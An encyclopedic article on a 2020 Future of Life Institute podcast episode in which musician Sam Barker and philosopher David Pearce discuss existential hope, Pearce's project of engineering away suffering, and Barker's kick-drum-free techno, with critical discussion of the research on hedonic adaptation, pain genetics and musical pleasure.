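# Sam Barker and David Pearce on paradise engineering and existential hope (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2020)

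## The episode, its speakers and the meaning of existential hope

The Future of Life Institute's *Sam Barker and David Pearce on Art, Paradise Engineering, and Existential Hope* is a podcast episode in which a musician and a philosopher discuss how good life could become if biotechnology ended suffering, and how music might be relevant to that goal. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, released it on 24 June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The podcast dealt mainly with existential risk, meaning threats on the scale of human extinction, but the host, Lucas Perry, said the pandemic had prompted him to turn to the hopeful side of the subject.

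The interview lasts just under an hour, with four of Barker's tracks played between sections of the conversation: "Maximum Utility", "Die-Hards Of The Darwinian Order", "Paradise Engineering" and "Hedonic Treadmill". A guest mix by Barker follows at 58:36. It has thirteen pieces, including three of Barker's own collaborations, and ends with an unreleased one made with the producer JakoJako. The Future of Life Institute also released the mix as a separate episode, wishing its listeners "inspiration and well-being", and links to it on SoundCloud, where it is titled "Hedonic Recalibration".

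Sam Barker produces electronic music in Berlin as Barker. He released *Debiasing* in 2018, and *BARKER 001* and the album *Utility* in 2019. David Pearce wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto for using technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the entry *David Pearce* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The association, now called Humanity+, promotes the use of technology to enhance human capacities.

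Pearce had already been on the podcast several times when someone recommended Barker's records to Perry. Perry noticed that Pearce's manifesto had inspired *Utility* and that the record had track titles such as "Gradients Of Bliss" and "Wireheading". He admired both the music and the philosophy and wanted to hear Barker and Pearce talk to each other.

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, whatever the experience is. If two people take the same walk to work and one finds it flat while the other finds it delightful, their experiences differ in hedonic tone. Classical utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, counting everyone equally. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness, and the strictest of them hold that only reducing suffering matters. Given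 a choice between curing one person's migraine and giving a thousand contented people a wonderful evening, a strict negative utilitarian would cure the migraine, while a classical utilitarian would first have to weigh the relief against the added happiness. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, but admits near the end of the episode to preferring an association with paradise engineering.

### What the term means

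Perry made "existential hope" the episode's theme and introduced it as the other side of existential risk. The phrase already had an exact meaning. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) arrived at it more or less by accident while trying to define existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord first consider defining an existential catastrophe as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They then imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under this definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But the world had already lost nearly everything worth having when the regime took power, so they want a definition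 that counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition covers the regime. It counts a risk as existential if it threatens to prematurely wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop well, and the regime does the latter. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story slightly, giving humanity a small chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is still an existential catastrophe, since people would have the same reasons as before to prevent it. But calling it one becomes awkward if humanity does escape, because the loss was not permanent. They trace the problem to Bostrom's treatment of "potential" as something a civilisation either has or has lost, when it comes in degrees.

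Their own definition therefore uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%. The takeover cuts expected value from nearly 100 to 1. If the regime later removes any chance of escape, expected value drops from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as another existential catastrophe, even though it destroys much less value, because they measure the loss as a fraction and this event eliminates all the expected value that was left.

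If the escape succeeds, expected value jumps from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They take the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Their leading example is the origin of life, and the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may be others, to the extent that they were not inevitable. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

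Suppose, as an invented example, that a good future is worth 100 and every other future is worth nothing. Without a lasting settlement between hostile powers, the chance of reaching the good future is 50%, so the expected value is 50. A settlement would raise the chance to 90% and the expected value to 90. If a rise from 50 to 90 counts as "much more", the settlement would be an existential eucatastrophe. If there is a 10% chance of the settlement, that 10% is the existential hope. It adds 4 to the expected value today, which is 10% of the possible gain of 40, and brings the total to 54.

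Someone who starts at 50% can at most double the expected value by making the good future more likely, so this route leads to a spectacular eucatastrophe only for people whose prospects are poor, like the subjects of the regime. A eucatastrophe can also come from raising the value of the good future itself, which is the kind Pearce has in mind. If redesigned minds made the good future worth 300 instead of 100, a 50% chance of it would be worth 150.

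### Whether the concept is useful

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts the definition with small amendments. The increase must be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates and suggests space settlement, friendly advanced AI and human enhancement as future ones. Paradise engineering would count as human enhancement.

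Greaves has more doubts about the concept's purpose. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that some people reduce existential risk by averting specific threats, while others increase existential hope by trying to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds the link between preparation and hope obscure, because if what comes is further danger, preparing for it is just a general way of reducing risk.

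There is also a structural reason why the two tend to merge. When a very good event is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, its happening would be a large gain and its failing to happen a large loss, so anyone who makes it likelier does both jobs at once. They come apart, Greaves points out, when the probability is close to either end. The settlement between hostile powers shows the pattern, although Greaves's model assumes a much wider gap than the one between 90 and 50:

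| Chance of the settlement | Expected value now | Change if it happens | Change if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | +36 | −4 |
| 50% | 70 | +20 | −20 |
| 95% | 88 | +2 | −38 |

The settlement would be an unexpected gain in the top row, where its absence would change little, but in the bottom row people already count on it and losing it would be a disaster. One extra percentage point of probability is still worth 0.4 in every row, so the work is worth the same whether a diplomat describes it as raising hope or lowering risk.

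That leaves the concept with the more modest use of directing attention. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that a missed eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because Bostrom measures against the best that humanity could reach. They argue for a separate word because people think more easily about events than about non-events. Greaves makes a similar point about space, where founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event but never founding one hardly is. A planner who lists only catastrophes may leave out the possibility of never founding one. Greaves calls it "somewhat open" whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that anyone can do much to bring about.

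### Perry's looser sense, and two claims inside it

Perry uses the term differently. In the introduction, existential hope reflects "all of our dreams, aspirations, and wishes for a better future", and Perry's list includes material abundance, an end to global poverty and factory farming, and aligned AI that helps to end involuntary suffering. Hope in this sense is an attitude, or the content of one, whereas for Cotton-Barratt and Ord it is a probability, which they say is objective. People living under a regime that is about to collapse without their knowing it therefore have a great deal of existential hope in the technical sense, but may feel none.

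The introduction also conflates two claims that need different kinds of support. Perry states one of them outright, that visions of a good future are a key part of why reducing existential risk matters. This is a claim about reasons, and for most people it is hard to dispute. Extinction would be terrible for those alive at the time, but the argument that it would be far worse than other disasters rests largely on what would have come afterwards. The strength of the claim depends on one's ethics, however. Greaves notes that views that put a very strong priority on reducing suffering are less likely to imply that premature extinction would be bad, and Pearce holds a view of this kind. Someone with such a view can still hope for a future without suffering, but has less reason to count the happiness that extinction would prevent as a loss.

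The other claim is that picturing a good future moves people to work for it. Perry only implies this, by setting out to "revitalize" hope in a bad year, but much of the conversation depends on it. Pearce asks how anyone could evoke such a future for "our dark, Darwinian minds", and Barker asks how to get people excited about it. The claim matters because it alone connects Perry's sense of the term with the technical one. Greaves remarks that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity's future, but that this would not make either one an existential catastrophe. Likewise, a listener who finishes Barker's mix convinced that all will be well has not made that any more likely, unless the conviction changes what the listener goes on to do.

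Perry offers no evidence that it does. The Future of Life Institute was already using the idea. Its earlier episode *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* came with the wish that listeners would leave it "inspired and motivated", both to prevent catastrophe and "to facilitate greatness", but that wish isn't evidence of an effect. A fair test would randomly assign people to a hopeful vision, an account of the dangers or something neutral, then compare what they gave, studied or worked on some months later. The result isn't obvious. A vivid picture of paradise might spur people to act, or they might enjoy it and do nothing more. It might also steer them towards the wrong task, since somebody inspired by the idea of lifelong bliss could take up neuroscience and never think about pandemics.

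Allison Duettmann, who created the website Existential Hope and was a guest on that earlier episode, seems to have recognized part of the difficulty. Duettmann wanted to replace fatalism with "intelligent optimism", but added that the change of outlook must come with "action items and tools that spark action" (quoted in Moore, 2018), so the site paired its reading lists with suggestions for what to do.

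### The term since 2020

The looser sense is the one that has spread, mostly through the Foresight Institute, the technology nonprofit where Duettmann works. Its Existential Hope programme aims to map "the futures worth aiming for" and the breakthroughs needed to reach them. It supports seven fellows a year, according to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page, and has made a free online course with the Future of Life Institute on imagining good futures with AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *Foresight Institute* (2026), listed $485,000 to expand the programme. The grant shows that a funder of risk reduction thinks hopeful visions are worth paying for, but not whether those visions change what people do.

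Pearce later discussed ending suffering in humans and other animals on the Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*. The hour-long episode appeared on 6 June 2025, the day after the podcast got its own feed. It is probably a reissue of *David Pearce* (2024), which Foresight released on an older feed in March of that year. The two episodes have the same length and cover much the same topics, and at least one other episode in the 2025 batch was a rerun, though Foresight does not say that this one is.

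Not everyone who uses the term shares Pearce's goal of paradise. SJ Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who wrote a book called *Existential Hope*, argued on the same podcast that aiming for a "happy ever after" might be dangerous, and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire.

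## Paradise engineering: Pearce's case for replacing suffering with degrees of well-being

Pearce has two aims. The first, the abolitionist project, is to use biotechnology to end all involuntary suffering in humans and other animals. The second and more ambitious, paradise engineering, is to go on to redesign minds so that ordinary life feels better than today's best moments. The boundary between them is hedonic zero, where an experience feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If everyone lived exactly at hedonic zero, the abolitionist project would be complete but paradise engineering would not have begun.

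In the current abstract of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, on the BLTC Research website, Pearce's ultimate objective is a world in which no experience falls below hedonic zero, but he also looks forward to lifelong happiness of an intensity "now physiologically unimaginable". In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appears on the website HedWeb, he says that maximising happiness lacks the moral urgency of abolishing suffering.

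### The argument of the 2007 talk

The talk's case for abolition comes down to five premises:

1. Suffering exists because it helped genes spread. Pain, jealousy and anxiety pushed our ancestors towards behaviour that left more descendants.
2. Better surroundings cannot lift mood for long past a person's hedonic set point, the partly heritable level around which it tends to vary.
3. Intelligent behaviour needs differences in feeling, not a particular level of feeling.
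4. Biotechnology can raise the level.
5. Agony has the same urgency whoever feels it.

Pearce bases his moral argument on the urgency of agony. Someone who has caught a hand in a door, he says, has no patience for a reminder of the finer things in life, because pain takes priority over everything else while it lasts. We stop giving it that priority when it ends or when it happens to somebody else, but Pearce attributes this to perspective. He argues that physics doesn't privilege any time, place or person, so suffering anywhere deserves the urgency we would give our own. Classical utilitarians already count everyone equally, and for them Pearce calls the project "Bentham plus biotechnology".

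Others can more easily object that someone in agony, who would give up almost anything to make it stop, may not be the best judge of what relief is worth. A patient who begs a dentist to stop halfway through may be glad the next day that the dentist carried on. The example of agony gives a strong reason to prevent extreme pain but a much weaker one to abolish disappointment, which Pearce also wants to do.

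### Wireheading, drugs or genes

Pearce considers three ways of raising well-being. One is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which he says is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. But wireheads would stop responding to their surroundings and would not want to raise children, so people who refused wireheading would replace any population that adopted it.

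Designer drugs might keep people happy and alert for life, without side effects or rising doses. Pearce thinks chemists could overcome the technical problems, but doubts that even keen abolitionists would want to medicate every child from birth.

That leaves genetic change, the route Pearce prefers. His model is the small minority of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are nearly always very happy, though happier at some times than others, and they tend to be energetic and productive. Pearce would make this temperament universal, then go beyond it by adding extra copies of the genes responsible. He argues that parents would drive the change, because few would pick a low set point for a future child. Pearce concedes that this isn't a rigorous argument. Parents who want a successful child might also accept some anxiety if they thought it would make the child work harder.

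The project extends to every animal that can suffer. Pearce expects cheap cultured meat to displace farming. In the wild, contraception would replace predation and starvation as the limit on numbers, while people redesigned ecosystems and rewrote the genomes of vertebrates. In *Compassionate biology* (2016), Pearce proposed doing this with gene drives, which are engineered traits that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so a change released in a few individuals can spread through a wild species. This would not require great altruism. Pearce points out that most shoppers will pay a penny more for free-range eggs, though sales fall sharply if the difference is 20 pence, and hopes that technology will make helping wild animals cost as little as the penny. Making the changes piecemeal may be the hard part, because if geneticists made gazelles less fearful without also changing lions,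 the lions would probably eat the gazelles.

### Moving the whole scale

"Gradients of bliss" is Pearce's phrase for a mind that still tells better from worse, but whose worst states are pleasant. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person's moods run from −5 to +5, and that genetic engineers add 11 to all of them:

| Experience | Today | Gradients of bliss | Wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning a hand | −5 | +6 | +16 |
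| A dull afternoon | 0 | +11 | +16 |
| Dinner with friends | +3 | +14 | +16 |
| The best day of one's life | +5 | +16 | +16 |

A burned hand now feels better than the best day used to, but it is still the worst experience on the list, so the person has the same reason as before to avoid it. The gaps between experiences also stay the same, so choices involving risk don't change. Someone who was indifferent between a dull afternoon (+11) and a coin toss between the worst experience (+6) and the best (+16) still is, because the toss averages +11. A wirehead feels equally good whatever happens, so has no reason to prefer one experience to another or to take a hand off a hot stove.

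This is why Pearce can say in the Future of Life Institute episode that the plan doesn't impose one person's paradise on another. Many traditional paradises are based on someone else's values, whereas higher set points would let people keep most of their own, "with complications". The 2007 talk gives the example of a listener who prefers Mozart to Beethoven and still does after coming to enjoy both far more.

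Feeling nothing, however, stays at zero, so preferences about sleep, anaesthesia and death can reverse. A person with a migraine at −4 would rather be asleep, but at +7 would rather be awake. The simple shift is also an idealisation, since Pearce believes that happier people find a wider range of things rewarding, which would change their preferences along with their mood. People whose set points geneticists raised before birth would not have chosen the new level themselves, even if they were later glad of it.

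Pearce would like to rewrite some preferences and increase empathy, though he calls this optional. Evolution has left people with many preferences that harm others, and the talk quotes a saying attributed to Genghis Khan about the joy of scattering one's enemies and seeing their cities in ashes. Adding 11 to every mood would not reorder a conqueror's preferences, so he would have the same reason to invade. If the changes to preferences and empathy stay optional, some of the cruelty may survive, although victims with redesigned minds would no longer suffer from it. Making them compulsory would impose a view of how people should be.

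### How far mood returns to its set point

The hedonic treadmill is the tendency of mood to drift back to a usual level, called the set point, after good or bad events. Pearce would keep the treadmill but raise the set point. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who described the treadmill in 1971, thought everyone returned to neutral. Diener, Lucas and Scollon revised this view in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006). In about three quarters of the samples Diener had reviewed, people reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion. Set points also differ from person to person, partly through inheritance, since identical twins raised apart resemble each other in well-being much more than fraternal twins raised apart.

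Those corrections help Pearce's case, which requires that set points vary and genes matter. The evidence gives less support to the idea that circumstances hardly count. Pearce told the Oxford audience that six months after an accident causing quadriplegia, people are typically neither more nor less unhappy than before. Claims like this usually go back to a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, which compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a control group. But the paralysed group was significantly less happy than the controls. Diener and colleagues calculated the gap as about 0.75 standard deviations, which would put the average injured person below roughly three quarters of the controls if scores follow a bell curve. The study also measured each person only once, so it could not show anyone adapting.

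In work published in 2007, Richard Lucas tracked people over time using two large national surveys from Germany and Britain. Participants who became disabled had answered the surveys for an average of seven years before the disability and continued for another seven after it. Their life satisfaction fell and recovered very little. Among those certified as fully disabled, it was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter, cautions that many of these people were older and in declining health, so the figures may not apply to a young person who recovers from an accident and then stays well.

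Pearce's one good defence is that Lucas measured life satisfaction, which is a judgement, whereas Pearce is talking about hedonic tone. An older study of people with spinal cord injuries found that happiness was their strongest emotion just two months after their accidents. But somebody can feel more happiness than sadness and still be much less happy than before, and the 1978 study, which did ask about happiness, found a large gap.

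Adaptation also varies with the event. According to Replication Index, unemployment lowers life satisfaction for as long as it lasts, and having a partner raises it, with no sign that the effect fades. Better housing fits Pearce's view more closely. In a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. They stayed happier with their housing, but their gain in life satisfaction disappeared within about 28 months.

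So Pearce goes too far in suggesting that wealth, eternal youth and everything else futurists wish for would leave average well-being about where it was for hunter-gatherers. The abolitionist project needs only the weaker claim that better conditions will never end suffering completely, and nothing in these studies contradicts that. It is less clear whether changing genes could easily adjust how much people suffer. Curatolo (2026), in *What Genetics Reveals About the Biology of Chronic Pain*, discusses a study of more than 1.2 million people that linked chronic pain to inflammation, brain function and genetic pathways shared with depression and insomnia. The study also found that DNA alone is a limited guide to who will develop chronic pain.

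### Pain as a warning

The psychologist Brock Bastian accepts that we should abolish suffering if we could, but doubts that gradients of bliss could serve the same function. In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (2020), a written debate with Pearce, Bastian argues that a drop in pleasure may make someone less keen to approach a reward, whereas sudden pain makes them pull away from danger. The fall from +16 to +6 is as large as the fall from +5 to −5, but a brain might not react to it as fast.

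People born unable to feel pain may bite through their tongues or walk on broken bones as children, and their joints often wear out early. Some of them lack a working version of Nav1.7, a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals. These injuries don't refute Pearce's proposal, because he wants to replace pain as a warning signal, but they show how much people's safety would depend on the replacement.

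Pearce's favourite case is a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She also had frequent memory lapses.

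Two genetic differences seem to be responsible. FAAH is an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis and helps to regulate pain and mood. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active, and is also missing a stretch of DNA from a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four controls. Her son has the deletion without the variant, and is less sensitive to pain than most people but more sensitive than she is.

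Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how the deletion has this effect. When they cut the same stretch of DNA out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, expression of the FAAH gene fell by about half. The missing DNA includes a short sequence that boosts FAAH, and without normal FAAH-OUT activity, chemical tags build up on the FAAH gene's switch and shut the gene down. None of the many drugs that block FAAH has reached the clinic, and one caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, apparently by acting on other targets. The Far Out Initiative, which Joshua Michael Sparks founded in 2023 in conversation with Pearce, wants to build a research programme on Cameron's case, according to Manifund's *An Update* (2026). The ion channel Nav1.7 is a rival target. *CRISPR*, a review for anaesthetists, describes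 an injection that turned down the channel's gene in mice and gave them lasting pain relief with no side effects.

Pearce (2026) writes that Cameron's case has begun to reveal "the genetic architecture of a life without suffering". She is evidence that someone can feel very little pain or anxiety and still reach old age, bring up two children and enjoy life, but she is weaker evidence for gradients of bliss. If her mind worked as Pearce proposes, a burn would feel like a sharp drop from one pleasant state to a less pleasant one. Instead, she often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning. Her hip had degenerated severely before she knew anything was wrong, and ABC News reported her saying that "it would be nice to have warning". Her experience with chillies is closer to what Pearce has in mind, because she feels a brief "pleasant glow" where other people feel burning.

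Pearce has suggested other replacements for pain as an alarm, including implants that would detect damage and respond to it without any feeling. On a philosophy forum, he acknowledged that a high tolerance for pain might encourage risky behaviour or weaken empathy, and that the social effects of a low-pain civilisation are unknown.

### Contrast, and the risk of getting stuck

Bastian's other main objection is that pleasure depends on contrast. In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), Bastian observes that a hot spa is far better after a freezing pool than after a lukewarm bath, and that a guest who never left a luxury resort would soon stop enjoying it. The book describes an experiment in which 167 students took either paracetamol or a placebo and rated forty pictures. Those on paracetamol reacted less strongly to both the unpleasant and the pleasant pictures. Bastian concludes that killing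 pain is likely to dull pleasure too.

Pearce replied in the debate that people with lifelong depression suffer horribly although they have no happiness to compare it with. Perhaps people can likewise be happy without having suffered. The spa and resort examples suggest that pleasure needs variety, but a range from +6 to +16 contains as much variety as today's range. Bastian's conclusion follows only if part of the range must lie below zero.

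Schopenhauer held something like this. On a reading that Knutsson quotes, pleasure is only relief at the removal of pain, so +6 would not describe anything. That is hard to reconcile with pleasures that follow no discomfort, such as the scent of a flower one happens to pass. Bastian suggests that people who lived in bliss might come to find its lower levels uncomfortable, so that the treadmill would bring +6 back below zero. This is a serious possibility, but hyperthymic people are some evidence that a high level can last. The paracetamol result concerns a single drug, and Cameron, who feels less pain than a person on any painkiller would, is talkative and happy. But her cheerfulness doesn't measure how intense her pleasures are.

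A happy civilisation might also stop improving. In *Objections*, a chapter of the manifesto on HedWeb, Pearce answers that even a very imperfect world without suffering would be far better than this one. Pearce adds that ordinary social reform can get stuck too, and that raising dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, makes people more inclined to explore. Pearce sounds less sure in a later interview, H+ Magazine's *The Genomic Bodhisattva* (2009), saying that suffering has always signalled that something is going wrong, and that without it a botched attempt could trap humanity in a "second-rate utopia". Pearce suggests people could choose a more adventurous temperament as well as a happier one, but admits to not being satisfied with this answer.

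If a civilisation settled permanently at +1 when +16 had been a real prospect, the loss could count as an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, even though nobody living there would suffer. A strict negative utilitarian would see no loss, because on that view happiness doesn't count for its own sake.

### Existential hope if only suffering counts

Pearce says he has "a very dark view of Darwinian life". He also says he wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* six weeks after starting selegiline, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine and gave him "just enough optimism" to begin. Late in the episode, Barker mentions reading about the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters choose not to have children, and Pearce says he is a "soft antinatalist".

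Antinatalists think it wrong, or at least regrettable, to bring new people into existence. The philosopher David Benatar bases his case on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. He concludes that a person who is never born avoids a harm and loses nothing.

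Pearce is only a soft antinatalist for a practical reason. People persuaded by antinatalism have fewer children, so each generation descends mainly from people who weren't persuaded, and any inherited inclination to have children grows stronger. Pearce concludes that the only way to end suffering is to rewrite human nature, and that this requires alliances with "fanatical life lovers".

Existential hope, the chance of an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future, still makes sense if only suffering counts. The best possible value is then zero, and everything else is negative. Some invented numbers show what Pearce could hope for:

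| Future | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|
| Suffering continues as now | −100 |
| Humans die out and wild animals live on | −90 |
| Biotechnology ends suffering after several centuries | −10 |
| All sentient life ends painlessly now | 0 |

If biotechnology has a 20% chance of ending suffering and things otherwise continue as now, the expected value is −82. Success would raise it to −10. The possibility of success gives Pearce a reason to want humanity to survive, since only humans could rescue wild animals. But if the chance of success fell below about 11%, human extinction would have a higher expected value, and the painless end of all sentient life ranks above every other future whatever the odds. The life lovers in Pearce's alliance would consider that outcome the worst. They and Pearce can work together because nobody has a way to bring it about, and because they all want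 biotechnology to succeed.

Paradise also adds no value in the table, where the third future is worth −10 whether people afterwards live at +16 or barely above zero. A strict negative utilitarian could therefore value superhuman bliss only as a way of attracting allies. Someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness can still value the bliss itself, which fits better with Pearce's enthusiasm for it.

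Pearce does not expect either aim to succeed soon. Pearce would love a hundred-year plan for getting rid of suffering, but thinks "the story of Darwinian life still has several centuries to go" and hopes this is too pessimistic. Some of Pearce's transhumanist colleagues expect a faster route through an intelligence explosion or a merger of humans and machines. The delay matters more to a negative utilitarian than to most people because, on that view, no amount of later happiness could make up for the suffering in between.

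## Music as a means to well-being: Barker's Debiasing and Utility

Pearce expects the end of suffering to take centuries, but a DJ can change how a roomful of people feel within minutes. Barker disliked how mechanical this seemed, and that eventually led him to Pearce.

Most house and techno tracks have a kick drum, a low thud on every beat. At some point the kick stops. Dancers recognise this as the start of a breakdown, a passage in which tension builds, and the lighting engineer may bring up the lights a little. The kick comes back at the climax, as everybody knew it would.

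Barker says in the Future of Life Institute episode that around 2014 or 2015 he was disillusioned with music and was reading about how social media keep people hooked. Likes arrive unpredictably, so people keep checking for them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had trained animals with schedules of reward in a cage now known as a Skinner box, and Barker began to see the DJ as the operator of one. He told the music technology site CDM that the purpose was to keep people on the dance floor as long as possible, "ultimately, in the club, drinking". He compared the kick drum to the card that cues a television audience to applaud.

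The applause card is the better comparison. Social media likes are addictive because they are unpredictable, whereas dancers know that the kick drum will return. Dancers have also chosen to come and, unlike Skinner's rats, can leave.

### Three biases and a hammer

To find out why the formula works, Barker turned to cognitive psychology and settled on three biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. Barker uses the term for the satisfaction of being right, as when a cymbal comes in where the listener expected it. The term fits loosely, because a listener who correctly predicts a cymbal hasn't misjudged any evidence. It would better describe a DJ who is sure that only a kick drum can fill a dance floor, and who remembers the nights that supported this belief and forgets the others.

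The illusion of truth effect makes a statement seem more believable after repetition. It might explain why producers believe that dance music needs a kick drum, since they rarely hear any without one. It can't explain why people enjoy a drum pattern, because a drum pattern doesn't state anything.

The mere-exposure effect, a preference for things because they are familiar, fits best. It could explain why dancers like the kick drum, but not why a steady beat makes them want to move. Liking what is familiar is also not obviously an error that needs correcting.

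Barker got the idea for an experiment from *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a book on scientific method by the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, which he read with the word "music" in place of "science". Kaplan's law of the instrument holds that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. Barker had sometimes felt like the nail, and he wondered what would happen if he took the hammer away.

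He gave a more practical account of the idea in Ralston's *Barker*, an interview for the magazine XLR8R in October 2019. On his first trip to Asia, in 2013, he realised that much of what he had planned to play wouldn't suit hot, humid places where people were more sober. Back in Berlin, he made synthesizer-only tracks to layer over other people's stripped-down techno, and found that adding drums spoiled his tracks. A few years later, in Hong Kong, he and a friend joked about playing a whole set that sounded like a breakdown and never reached a climax. The two accounts are compatible, but Barker may have used psychology partly to make sense of something he was already doing.

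### Making dance music without the kick

Barker layered several synthesizers to make the thickest chords he could, then used a modular synthesizer to open and close the sound rapidly, turning a continuous drone into a string of pulses. Leaving out the kick drum, which usually takes up much of the low end, let him make everything else louder and push the bass further.

At weekends he played one or two of these tracks in his DJ sets, watched how people reacted and took notes back to the studio. If they looked lost, he might add something on the beat. The new track often failed, so he always had another record ready and could pass the failure off as a little breakdown. At a live show in November 2017 he connected his equipment wrongly and lost most of the punch from the bass line he was using in place of a kick drum, but people still danced.

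Ostgut Ton, the house label of the Berlin club Berghain, released four of the tracks as *Debiasing* in June 2018. None has a kick, snare or clap, according to the label's notes (Ostgut Ton, *Debiasing*, 2018). Barker removed these sounds but kept much of their function. Resident Advisor's reviewer described "Look How Hard I've Tried" as ticking at 135 beats per minute, with a synthesizer "slamming on every downbeat".

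In "Posmean", released a year later on *Utility*, he tried to go further by making no beat clearly the first of the bar, so that listeners could find their own grid. The track felt random to him, "as if my brain needed something to grab onto", so he added a faint tick on the quarter beat, which kept time without marking where the bar began.

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Barker says that *Debiasing* "kind of succeeded". DJs played it in techno, ambient and electro sets, as if removing the most functional element had made the music more functional. When Ralston asked what he had concluded about whether dancing to electronic music is just learned behaviour, he replied, "Not sure really." Kickless tracks were received better once people knew about the idea, although some had worked before that. Even the successes didn't get a "fist-pumping response". Barker sometimes felt that people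 weren't sure how to behave but didn't find the music horrible enough to leave.

Barker later added another reason for the record's success. He told McKinney (2025) in *Tone Glow 185* that an ambient label would have made it "an uptempo ambient record", whereas Ostgut Ton and the association with Berghain marked it as techno. Familiarity and reputation therefore helped an experiment that he had designed to get past people's biases. Jeff Mills, Actress and others had also made beatless techno before him, and Barker acknowledges that the idea isn't his. A DJ could test it more cleanly by playing the same track with and without its kick to similar crowds who had never heard of Barker.

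### Whether predictable pleasure is a cheap trick

Barker describes the "little dopamine rush" that people get when something predictable happens as "a cheap trick". *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), by Vincent Cheung and colleagues, examines how prediction affects enjoyment of music. They trained a computer model on 80,000 chords from American pop hits, as a stand-in for a listener's long experience of pop music. For each chord, the model estimated how uncertain a listener would be beforehand and how surprised afterwards. Surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the chord that arrived. Uncertainty is the average surprise of all the chords that might have come, weighted by their probabilities.

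Thirty-nine people rated how pleasant they found the chords in thirty progressions from the songs. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* that the team had removed the words and melodies and made every chord 2.4 seconds long. People found chords pleasant when the chords broke a confident expectation or confirmed an uncertain one.

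Some invented numbers show the difference. In a predictable passage, suppose that one chord has a 97% chance of coming next and three others have 1% each. In an uncertain passage, the likeliest chord has a 70% chance and thirty others have 1% each:

| Passage | Uncertainty (bits) | Chord that arrives | Surprise (bits) | Especially pleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.24 | The likeliest | 0.04 | No |
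| Predictable | 0.24 | An unlikely one | 6.64 | Yes |
| Uncertain | 2.35 | The likeliest | 0.51 | Yes |
| Uncertain | 2.35 | An unlikely one | 6.64 | No |

If the pattern found for chords also holds for drums, a kick that returns exactly when everyone expects it shouldn't give much pleasure. That fits Barker's boredom with the formula but not his explanation of why it works. A DJ who keeps the crowd guessing about when the kick will return could make it much more enjoyable. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* reports the same pattern for melodies and suggests that people may find it rewarding to form predictions and test them. If so, the pleasure comes from learning, which makes it seem less shallow.

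Barker's idea that listeners learn what to expect has better support. Cheung and colleagues played the same progressions to 25 other people and asked how surprising the chords were. Knowledge of musical structure, which people acquire through long exposure, explained more than twice as much of the variation in their answers as the immediate sound did.

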